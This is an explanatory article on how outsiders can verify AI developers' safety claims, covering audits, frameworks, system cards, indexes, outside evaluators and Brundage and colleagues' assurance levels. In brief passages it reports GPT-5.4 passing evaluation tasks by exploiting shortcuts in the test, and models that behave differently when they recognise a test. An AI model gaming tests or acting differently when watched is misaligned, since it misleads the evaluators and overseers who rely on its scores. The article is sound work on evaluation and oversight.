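# Verifying AI Trustworthiness: Why Outside Evidence Lags Behind Risk Mitigation

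## What it takes to show outsiders that an AI system can be trusted

Companies that build or use artificial intelligence have many ways to reduce the harm it may do. They test systems before release, pay people to attack them (red-teaming), write internal policies and monitor what happens afterwards. Buyers, regulators, insurers and the public have far fewer ways to find out whether any of this works. Methods meant to help them do so, from audits to certificates, are collectively called assurance.

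A company can make an AI system safer without giving outsiders evidence that it has done so. For example, a hospital might want software that reads emergency head scans and flags suspected bleeding in the brain. Two companies offer it a product, and both promise rigorous testing, safe performance and continuous monitoring in almost the same words. Suppose the first company spent a year testing on scans from hospitals it had never worked with, found that its software missed bleeds in elderly patients, and fixed the fault, while the second ran its model once on leftover training data. The first company has reduced a risk, but its promises don't show the hospital this, because the second company could make the same promises without doing the work.

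The hospital could try to find out for itself, but it would need a large set of scans with known diagnoses, people who can design the test, and cooperation from both vendors. The next hospital would have to do it all again. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that buyers of the most capable AI systems don't each have to run their own assessment if they can rely on a shared, independent one, and that this matters most for organisations without AI experts on staff.

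### Deserving trust and showing it

Trust is an attitude, such as a hospital's belief that a product is likely enough to give good results to be used with patients. Trustworthiness is a property of the product. A trustworthy product does in use what people rely on it to do, without unacceptable harm. A hospital can therefore trust a bad product or reject a good one. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) expected both mistakes wherever people cannot check AI developers' claims.

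Verification means checking a claim with evidence that does not rest only on the claimant's word. Evaluation is a looser term for measuring how a system or a company behaves. A vendor that measures its software's miss rate has evaluated the software, but the figure remains unverified until someone else can check it.

Process evidence is a record of the steps an organisation took, such as the policies it wrote, the reviews it held and the tests it ran. Outcome evidence is a record of what happened to people and institutions once the system was in use. For the hospital, that would be how many bleeds went unnoticed before and after the software arrived. Many numbers in a sales pitch look like outcomes but aren't. A miss rate on 5,000 stored scans is a metric, meaning a quantity with a fixed rule for measuring it, but it describes how the software performed in a test. On the ward, doctors may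 ignore the alarms, or rely on them and stop looking carefully.

Standards bodies classify assessors by their stake in the deal. The first party is the maker, the second party is the buyer or user, and a third party is anyone else with no stake in the result. According to *conformity assessment approaches*, a guide from the American National Standards Institute, makers may test and inspect their own products and declare that they conform, and buyers may test them too, but neither may certify them. Certification is a third party's formal statement that a product, system or organisation meets a standard. Conformity assessment means any procedure that shows something meets specified requirements. It includes the maker's own declaration, so a buyer can't tell from the phrase alone whether an outsider checked the product.

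An audit is a structured examination against stated criteria that ends in a reported conclusion, and a company's own staff can carry one out. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, consider internal audits important for improving products but note that outsiders don't find them credible, partly because each company runs them differently and rarely shares the results.

Accreditation is a formal finding that an auditor or certifier is competent and impartial. *Conformity assessment* (2020), ISO/IEC's international vocabulary for the field, applies the term only to the bodies that do the assessing, so a vendor that advertises an "accredited" AI product is misusing the word.

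### From a claim to a consequence

Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describe how this works for ordinary products. An assessor compares an object with a specified requirement, gathers evidence such as a test report, decides whether the evidence is good enough and issues a statement. Someone then keeps checking that the statement remains true, which is called surveillance. They add that one missing or badly done step can change how much anyone should rely on the whole assessment.

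An outsider deciding whether to trust an AI system needs six steps to be completed in order: a claim, a criterion for judging it, evidence, an assessor, a published conclusion and a consequence. Good work on one step does not make up for a failure in another.

A claim can be too vague to check. No result would contradict "clinically safe", for example. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues called for verifiable claims, meaning statements that are precise enough to be false and that evidence and argument can make look more or less likely. Their examples of typical promises from AI developers range from following a stated protocol for handling data, which an outsider could check, to acting in line with society's interests, which is nearly impossible to check. The hospital needs a claim something like "misses fewer than 3 in 100 bleeds at hospitals that supplied no training data".

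A precise claim can still meet the wrong criterion. In Carnahan and Phelps's example, passing a standard that covers a coffee pot's cord but not its heating element doesn't give confidence that the pot is electrically safe. For the hospital, the equivalent would be a standard that covers the encryption of patient records but not missed bleeds. Carnahan and Phelps also prefer performance standards to design standards where possible. A performance standard for a water pipe sets the pressure it must withstand and a way to test for it, while a design standard prescribes copper of a certain gauge and diameter, even if another pipe would work better. A requirement that a company have a risk committee looks a lot like a design standard.

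Evidence needs an argument that ties it to the claim. Safety engineers in aviation, nuclear power and defence use a scheme called Claims, Arguments, Evidence to set out this link, and Brundage and colleagues suggested in 2020 that AI auditing could build on it. In the hospital's case, the evidence is a miss rate on stored scans and the claim is about next year's patients. The argument has to explain why the miss rate supports the claim, including whether the scanners are similar, whether the patients are as old, and whether the vendor has changed the software since. Brundage and colleagues wrote in 2026 that public information about the most capable AI models rarely lets a reader judge whether test results generalise, or whether the company softened or withheld the bad ones.

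Even when the evidence is sound, the assessor may be unfit to judge it. A consultancy may never have handled medical images, for example, or may get half its income from the vendor. Accreditation is meant to catch both problems, but it is immature for AI. *Mind the Gap*, a paper from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation, describes the accreditation criteria for outside auditors as still evolving.

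Even if all of that goes well, the assessor's report may stay in the vendor's files. It may well improve the software, but the hospital still has to rely on the vendor's brochures. Even a published conclusion becomes outdated. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model, to the software around it or to the way people use it can make an accurate finding misleading within days or weeks. They want every audit finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to expire when those conditions are no longer met.

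Finally, audit results must have consequences. A hospital locked into a five-year contract can do little about a damning audit in year two. And if a vendor doesn't risk a lost sale, a fine or a withdrawn certificate by failing, it has little reason to choose a rigorous audit over a lenient one. Buyers will then mostly see passes from lenient audits.

### How much the outsider still takes on trust

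Every kind of evidence requires outsiders to take something on trust, but some kinds require much more than others. If a company only reports its own results, outsiders have to trust its honesty, its competence and its choice of what to mention. If it also publishes its methods and test data, other people can find mistakes and perhaps repeat the work, but they still have to assume that the company has not left out any bad runs. Outside testers who query the product as ordinary customers do not have to rely on the company's calculations, but they see only the version on public sale and have to guess about the rest.

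When a third-party auditor has access to a company's private records, outsiders can place much of their trust in the auditor instead of the company. They must still trust the company to some extent, because the auditor relies on it to disclose every relevant system and record. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit can give in a frontier developer, a company building the most capable general-purpose models. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them at the lower levels, but could rule out serious deception at the highest. In January 2026 the group put the best existing practice at level 1 and judged levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible.

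Formal verification requires the least trust in anyone's honesty. It produces a mathematical proof that a program has some property, and anyone with the proof and a checking program can confirm every step. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes such proofs of security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, but these proofs don't show how an AI model will behave. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, point out that a checked proof covers only its own model of the program and its own specification, so a person still has to judge whether those match what people care about.

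The ordering is therefore a poor guide to usefulness. The hospital would learn more from a decent audit of missed bleeds than from a flawless proof that the software never crashes. Most claims that matter to a buyer are like those about missed bleeds, which is why Brundage and colleagues used "verifiable" in the looser sense in 2020, to mean that evidence can make a claim more or less likely without settling it for certain.

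### From ethics principles to verifiable claims

In the late 2010s, AI companies often responded to public concern by publishing ethics principles. By 2019, more than 80 organisations had done so, including Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, and their principles tended to cover safety, security, fairness and privacy. The principles were not binding and outsiders had no good way to check whether companies followed them, and critics began to talk of "ethics washing".

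A workshop in April 2019 looked for better ways for AI developers to back up what they say about their systems, and Brundage and colleagues published the results a year later. They wanted developers to have something comparable to the laws, institutions, norms and technology that airline passengers rely on instead of manufacturers' publicity about safety. They were also concerned about competition, because a developer that cannot check whether its rivals are being careful has a reason to be less careful itself.

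The report made ten recommendations. Some were technical, such as keeping records that let an investigator reconstruct an accident, or measuring in detail the computing power that one project used. Others were institutional, such as rewarding people who find bias and safety flaws, and sharing information about incidents between companies. On third-party auditing, the report recommended only a task force to research how to conduct and fund audits, because there were no settled techniques for auditing AI. It also acknowledged that some important claims cannot be verified, and that a developer can prove everything it says and still hold bad values or operate where the law is weak.

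The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration made a similar argument in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024). It held that those who release AI systems should bear the burden of proof for as long as the systems are in use. The agency thought that voluntary certification could help buyers navigate the market if it was rigorous and independent enough. It considered compulsory certification of every AI system impractical, and worried that compulsory schemes could protect large incumbents from new competitors.

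The gap was still there in 2026. In January, Brundage and colleagues, by then a mostly different group, wrote that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. In July, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) reached much the same conclusion in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*. The first group was arguing for auditing and the second for certification, so both had some reason to present the gap as wide. But the comparison with company accounts holds up. Public companies in the United States have outside auditors, and a board created by Congress in 2002 inspects and disciplines those auditors. In January 2026, a similar body for AI was still only a recommendation.

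### Six questions to ask of any scheme

Attempts to provide outside evidence about AI now range from companies' own reports to crash statistics for driverless cars. They differ so much that it helps to ask the same six questions about each: who checks, what they check, what criterion they use, what access they have, who sees the result, and what happens if it is bad.

An assessor may be a first, second or third party, but it also matters who chose the assessor and who is paying. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. The assessor may check a model, a product built on that model, or the company behind both, and these are easy to confuse. A good test result for a language model gives the hospital little evidence about a product that combines the model with other software and is used by tired doctors at night.

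A criterion is suspect when the company being audited wrote it. An auditor who only holds companies to their own promises will favour the ones that promise little. Brundage and colleagues imagine a developer whose only claim is that it thought about safety before deploying a system. An auditor could confirm this, but outsiders would learn nothing useful from it. They therefore want auditors to apply outside standards as well.

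Access can be limited to sending queries through the interface that customers use, which researchers call black-box access. Broader access can include the model's internal workings, its training data, and versions with most of the safeguards removed, which show what the model could do if the safeguards failed. Some of the most revealing evidence comes from board minutes, staff interviews and user complaints, which can show whether a company follows its published policy.

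Companies have fair reasons to keep some of this evidence private, since some details would help attackers or competitors. Brundage and colleagues accept that a company's board, and sometimes a regulator, may get the full audit report while everyone else gets a summary or a redacted version. The public then has to trust whoever summarized or redacted the report. A bad result can lead to a fine, a lost contract, a delayed release, a withdrawn certificate, or no consequence at all. If no company has yet failed a scheme, outsiders can learn what would follow a failure only by reading the scheme's rules.

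## Company safety frameworks and model reports

Frontier developers publish two main kinds of safety document. A safety framework sets out which severe risks a company will test its models for and what it will do if the results are bad. A system card (also called a model card or model report) comes out with a new model and describes the tests the company ran, the results and the safeguards it added. The work behind these documents is some of the most developed risk mitigation in the industry, but the company runs most of the tests, usually writes the criteria, and decides what to publish.

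### What a framework commits a company to

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates the first version to September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, that version defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. Under it, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't get the safeguards ready before a model reached the next level.

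Ideally, such a framework is a set of if-then rules. A company pairs a measurable sign of danger, such as a score on a test of virology skills, with a measurable standard for safeguards, such as the share of dangerous requests its filters must block. If a model shows the sign of danger, the company has to meet the safeguard standard or hold the model back. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the nonprofit evaluator METR, lists other elements that companies tend to include, such as a timetable for testing, some form of oversight and a procedure for updating the policy.

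At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies pledged to publish safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve that had been published and named six signatories, including the French company Mistral, that had not published one. The researchers, from the AI risk management nonprofit SaferAI, rated each company from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and two other colleagues reviewed every score. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider".

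Anthropic scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because of the criteria, which SaferAI took from an earlier proposal led by one of its own members and calls aspirational. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The more informative figure is 51%, the score of a hypothetical company that copied its rivals' best answer on every criterion without inventing anything new.

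Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most used phrases such as "as appropriate" for their biggest decisions, including whether to pause. An outsider reading such a framework can't predict what the company will do, and may not be able to tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

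Stelling and colleagues scored what the frameworks contain, so a company could do well even if it set a threshold far too high or ignored its framework altogether. They give the example of xAI, which had committed to sharing its test results and then released Grok 4 without a model card. The company had also removed specific capability thresholds that appeared in its draft framework, and Grok 4's results on hacking tests were above the draft's thresholds.

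Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. The SaferAI scores predate February 2026, when Anthropic moved to version 3.0 of its policy. According to GovAI, the company's main justification was a collective action problem, in which catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do and a developer that slows down alone falls behind. By July, the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as having weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. Anthropic's argument may well be right, but outsiders are still left with a criterion that the company can change when keeping it becomes burdensome.

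### Following one claim in a system card

Anthropic's *System Card*, published in September 2026, covers a model that comes in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is directly available only to vetted customers. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, a level it calls CB-1, but that it falls short of CB-2, the level at which it could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

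Anthropic held the CB-2 judgement "with some uncertainty". For Mythos 5, an earlier model, Anthropic had already called the same judgement much less clear than before.

A reader who wanted to check the CB-2 claim would need at least four things:

- The test items. Anthropic describes its tasks, which include modelling and designing RNA sequences, and sessions in which experts and non-experts try to get dangerous help from the model. A description shows roughly what a test covers. To judge how hard it is, a reader needs a sample question with a graded answer.
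- The effort spent on elicitation, meaning how hard the testers tried to get the model's best performance. For the RNA task, Anthropic gives this: two hours of tool use, a graphics processor, and one million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes).
- A human baseline. Anthropic gives the conditions for the RNA task here as well. It told its human participants to spend no more than two to three hours.
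- The rule for deciding. Anthropic defines CB-2 in words, and a reader can't work out from the definition which combination of results would have put the model over the line.

In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers tried to check Anthropic's conclusion that the model doesn't reach CB-2, using public evidence. They agreed that it probably doesn't, but were much less satisfied with how Anthropic decided this. The decision rested mostly on the judgement of human experts, possibly fewer than ten, and only three of them gave feedback on chemical weapons.

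The reviewers also suspected that the RNA test understated the model's ability because the humans had more resources. A million tokens cost about $50, and a research scientist in the field earns the equivalent of $150 to $250 an hour. The reviewers estimated that the humans had received two to ten times the model's resources, though their figures for wages and tokens alone give six to fifteen times. Money is a crude way to compare a person with a model, but models often do better on hard problems with a bigger budget. Anthropic could settle the question by showing how the score changes as the budget grows.

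Their strongest complaint was that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological risk before release. The company had, however, let outsiders examine a near-final version of the model for other risks, such as dangerous autonomy.

The next model, Mythos 5.2, was released in November, and its system card raised the same difficulty about the decision rule. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes commentaries on system cards, quotes its biology results. Teams used the model on two research scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. In the first, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the second. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no submission scored above 3 out of 10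 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model was poor at identifying which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

Some of these numbers suggest the model would be enormously useful to a weapons team, while others suggest it would be a poor substitute for an expert. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but asked what higher number would have changed that conclusion. Without that number, outsiders can find the conclusion plausible, as he and the earlier reviewers did, but cannot show that it is wrong.

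*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) criticized most companies for reporting test results from either before or after they added safeguards, but not both. Its example was two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which both answered 70% to 75% of questions correctly on a test of hazardous chemistry knowledge. When the researchers reworded the questions as dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. A reader who saw only the knowledge scores would have thought the two models equally risky.

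### Three model reports against one checklist

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined older models' reports more systematically. They covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose spring 2025 reports were among the most detailed of their time. They checked every chemical and biological benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) in these reports against STREAM, a reporting standard that all three companies had helped to write. STREAM has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives to each other, so at most 23 apply to any one test.

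For most tests, two analysts worked separately and then settled their differences in a meeting with the third. The analysts also sent their findings to the companies for comment. On each report's best-documented test, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 23 for Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best reporting from all three companies combined at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria.

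None of the three reports met the other seven. No company printed an example question, gave full details of elicitation, or stated concretely what evidence would overturn its conclusion about the model. Mowshowitz was still complaining about that last omission a year and a half later.

Small omissions can change what a result appears to mean. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, which suggests no progress. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, which developed the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI stated which version it had used but didn't warn readers that the easier one might no longer distinguish the two models.

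Google DeepMind's chart in the Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so it showed that Gemini was improving but not whether it matched human experts. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, although the human scores for one test came from a harder version.

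### What the indexes can measure

Few buyers will go through a system card with a checklist. Indexes turn these documents into scores that people can compare, but the scores can reflect only what companies choose to publish.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of disclosure, from the sources of training data to protection for whistleblowers. The average was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The two years aren't strictly comparable, because the team rewrote the indicators and added some secretive companies, such as xAI. But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it used for training, but not in 2025.

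This index measures openness, so a company could earn points for publishing terrible safety results. IBM scored highest with 95, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the questions in its tests. If the overlap is large, a high test score may mean only that the model has memorized the answers.

The Future of Life Institute tries to grade companies on safety itself. For its July 2026 index, it gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, and a panel of seven experts gave letter grades in six areas. Anthropic got a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The experts could weigh the indicators as they saw fit, so the grades are informed opinions more than measurements. A few indicators have little to do with product safety, such as whether a company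 answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable.

Some of the evidence doesn't depend on the companies' own claims. The index uses published benchmarks from outside groups such as Stanford University, and this edition adds reported safety incidents, which are closer to evidence of outcomes. Most of the rest comes from company disclosures. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify these and "must assume official reports are truthful". It couldn't assess, for instance, how much companies spend to protect their models from theft, because they rarely publish this.

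The rankings also differ. Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework contained more explicit commitments. The Future of Life Institute, which looks at a much wider range of practices, puts Google DeepMind well ahead. Both may be right about what they measured, but neither clearly shows a buyer which company's model deserves more trust.

### Why companies hold back detail

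Companies have reasons to leave information out. A worked example from a bioweapons test could help someone build a weapon. Test questions that appear online can end up in the next model's training data and spoil the test. Details of training data and computing power may be valuable to competitors, and Wan and colleagues found that these are among the subjects companies are most secretive about. Precise commitments can create legal liability, and candour gives critics more material.

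But these reasons explain only some of the gaps. Telling the public what result would have put Mythos 5.1 over the CB-2 threshold, or how many experts took part, wouldn't obviously help anyone make a weapon. Some of what Reed and colleagues found missing, such as the number of questions in a benchmark, was already public in the original paper, and a company could have copied it from there. A company can often publish a sensitive example question with the dangerous parts blacked out, as OpenAI has done, and one example does little to spoil a private test.

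The usual proposal for details that do need to stay secret is to have a third party examine them in confidence. STREAM still gives a company credit for information it withholds on security grounds if a third party attests to it. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 wanted a more thorough check, in which an assessor sees all the non-public data behind the decision, gets answers to follow-up questions and publishes a conclusion. They cited SecureBio's review of a recent Anthropic risk report as an example. Since such reviews are possible, secrecy is a weak reason for Anthropic not to have one at each major release.

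### What California and New York require

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the July index as a sign that the companies' voluntary system is eroding before governments have a durable replacement. Some governments do at least require publication. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's announcement of its new framework, names California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the measures that require frontier developers to create and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks.

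Stelling and colleagues report that the California law requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only inside the company. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

Neither Anthropic nor Stelling and colleagues mention any requirement in these laws that an outsider check whether what a company publishes is true. Illinois has gone further, with a law that requires audits. The threat of a fine in California gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but someone has to discover a broken promise first, and the company itself holds much of the evidence.

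The fine also encourages vague promises. A developer that names a test and a threshold takes on more legal risk than one that writes "we may consider pausing", which gives the state little to enforce.

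## Outside evaluators at frontier AI companies

Some outsiders see part of the evidence that frontier developers hold. Developers invite a small number of nonprofits, specialist firms and government institutes to test their models, read internal documents and, since 2026, work inside their offices. These evaluators have sometimes publicly disagreed with a company about its risks. But the company usually decides whom to invite, what to show them and how much of the evidence the public can read.

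### Who gets in, and on what terms

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that the organisations specialising in this work had only a few hundred full-time staff between them. The UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. METR had between 21 and 50 people, and Apollo Research, which looks for deception by AI models, had 15 to 20. Money is becoming less scarce, at least for METR, whose *Updates* page records about $71 million in commitments raised in the six months to August 2026.

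Outside evaluation is voluntary except where a law requires an audit. Brundage and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic had ongoing relationships with outside evaluators, while Google DeepMind mentioned outside testers without naming them. Meta, Mistral and xAI were less consistent. Brundage and colleagues knew of no Chinese model that a third party had tested before release.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives the company's reasons for agreeing to outside tests: they can confirm its safety claims, reveal its blind spots and build trust.

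The company and the evaluator usually negotiate a confidential contract from scratch, covering what the evaluator will examine, what access they get and what they may publish. Regulators and the public rarely see the terms. Evaluators seldom get more than a few weeks, and often only days. They also need the company's goodwill to see its next model, so they have a reason to soften criticism even when the company doesn't pay them.

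Brundage and colleagues based some of this on their own experience. Their co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and the nonprofit lab Transluce, who know the contracts at first hand. These co-authors would benefit if companies let in more evaluators, but their account of short deadlines and restricted access fits what the companies have published.

### What evaluators can see

Gray-box access combines black-box queries with a partial view of how the model reaches an answer, such as its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before replying). White-box access lets evaluators examine the model itself, including its internal activity as it runs and its weights (the numbers it learned in training).

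Researchers use "outside-the-box access" to mean access to material other than the model itself, such as training data, source code, logs and internal documents. An evaluator can have much of this material without access to the model's weights.

Most evaluators had only black-box access when Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field. The deepest access they knew of in private pilots consisted of some internal documents, chains of thought, versions of the model without safeguards, one staff interview and some private assurances. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) confirms that METR and Apollo Research have been able to read its models' reasoning in evaluations since GPT-5.

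The playbook also gives an example of how scores alone can mislead. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a person. GPT-5.4 at first seemed able to handle tasks of about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had passed some tasks by exploiting shortcuts in the test, and without those passes the estimate fell to about 6 hours. An outsider who saw only the first scores would have believed the 13-hour estimate.

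A test can also make a model look weaker than it is. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised a model's budget in a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. Outside evaluators usually have a fraction of a developer's computing power, so when they report that a model can't do something, the model may only have run out of tokens. OpenAI recommends that evaluators describe such a score as a lower bound.

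Brundage and colleagues describe more mundane obstacles, such as companies that allow evaluators only a few queries, change the model halfway through a test, or decline to promise not to train on the test questions. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which makes a reassuring result weaker evidence of how they will behave in ordinary use.

Timing is also a problem, because evaluators have mostly tested the finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while a company is using the model internally. Other risks depend on how well the company monitors its models and responds to worrying behaviour, which testing the model alone cannot show. Apollo Research argues that testing the final version could not have caught a recent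 incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

Companies take a risk when they share more with outside evaluators. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models and had later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. One way to reduce this risk is to have evaluators work on the company's premises and use its computers, as banks and law firms already do when they inspect a firm's secrets before a merger.

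### Four levels of assurance, tried on one claim

The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose apply to bad findings as well as good ones. An auditor could conclude with very high assurance that a company's security is terrible.

A company might claim that its model weights are protected against theft. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the company's filters or monitoring, and thieves have already taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier companies. The company's claim is too vague to check, but it could be made more precise by saying that only 30 named employees can copy the weights of its best model and that an attempt by anyone else sets off an alarm.

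An AAL-1 audit covers one AI system and lasts from a few weeks to a few months. The auditor can query several versions of the model, switch off some safeguards, read a limited set of internal documents and interview key staff, but has to accept most of what the company says without verifying it. The audit can reveal a dangerous ability that shows up in standard tests, or an obvious contradiction between a policy and the company's documents, but it can't show whether staff follow the policy when they aren't being observed.

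To check how the weights are protected, the auditor would read the security policy and ask the head of security how the alarm works. Querying the model wouldn't help because its answers don't show who can copy it. The auditor might find another document that lists 200 people with access, not 30. If the auditor found no such discrepancy, they could report only that the company describes sensible protections and that the documents don't contradict this description.

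An AAL-2 audit takes months at least and relies mainly on evidence that auditors gather themselves. They get gray-box access, internal safety arguments, records of decisions and past incidents, and interviews with staff in several departments. They rerun a sample of the company's tests and check that the model they examine is the one customers use. They still assume that their samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

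These auditors could compare a sample of access logs with the list of 30 names, and read the reports on earlier security incidents. They could also hire specialists to try to steal the weights. A successful theft would disprove the claim, but if the specialists failed, a more skilled attacker, such as a foreign intelligence agency, might still succeed. The auditors could miss a copy they didn't know to look for, such as one in a customer's data centre.

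An AAL-3 audit would cover everything the company does and last for years. A team of accredited auditors would have white-box access to every model, see major decisions as the company makes them, and monitor its use of computing power for signs of undisclosed training. Someone other than the company would pay the auditors. The team would catch most concealment, as long as the monitoring worked and at least one auditor was honest and competent.

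With that access, auditors could keep their own inventory of every copy of the weights and get an alert whenever one moved. They could then confirm that the 30 employees are the only people in the company with access to the weights. Somebody might still have tampered with the monitoring system or the chips it runs on.

AAL-4 is for cases where outsiders must assume that the company, or a government backing it, will cheat if it can. Several audit teams, independent of one another, would inspect sites without warning, use logs that reveal any tampering, and take apart samples of the hardware. Brundage and colleagues borrow from arms control, and suggest that the United States and China might need something like AAL-4 to rely on each other's AI safety commitments.

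At this level, auditors could conclude that nobody had copied the weights in violation of the rules, even if the company's own executives had wanted to hand them over secretly. The remaining doubts would be about theft methods that no expert has thought of and unknown flaws in the cryptography.

In January 2026, when only AAL-1 was achievable, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 could follow by the middle of the year if the field agreed on methods and on ways to protect trade secrets. They thought AAL-3 could follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 at the earliest, and only if large investments began soon. They guessed that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. These are loose estimates, and nobody had yet done an audit above AAL-1. For theft, though, the levels that can rule out deception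 matter most, because an insider who steals will also try to deceive the auditor.

### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. He wanted every frontier company to do the same and compared the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started.

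Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, desks and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can, however, make METR redact sensitive information. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

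The first major result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models now that AI does some of the research. Faster progress could bring dangerous abilities before anyone has prepared safeguards for them.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from 12 August. Most of the work therefore predates the October announcement. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. The review looks closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1 in its length and range of evidence, but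 it covered one question, not the company's safety practices as a whole.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

Readers can't check much of the reasoning behind these numbers, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR said much of the redacted evidence could plausibly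 be interpreted in several ways, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

Even so, the public learned something that Anthropic had left out of its own report. In a risk report published in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI in its own research at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version, which METR could read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

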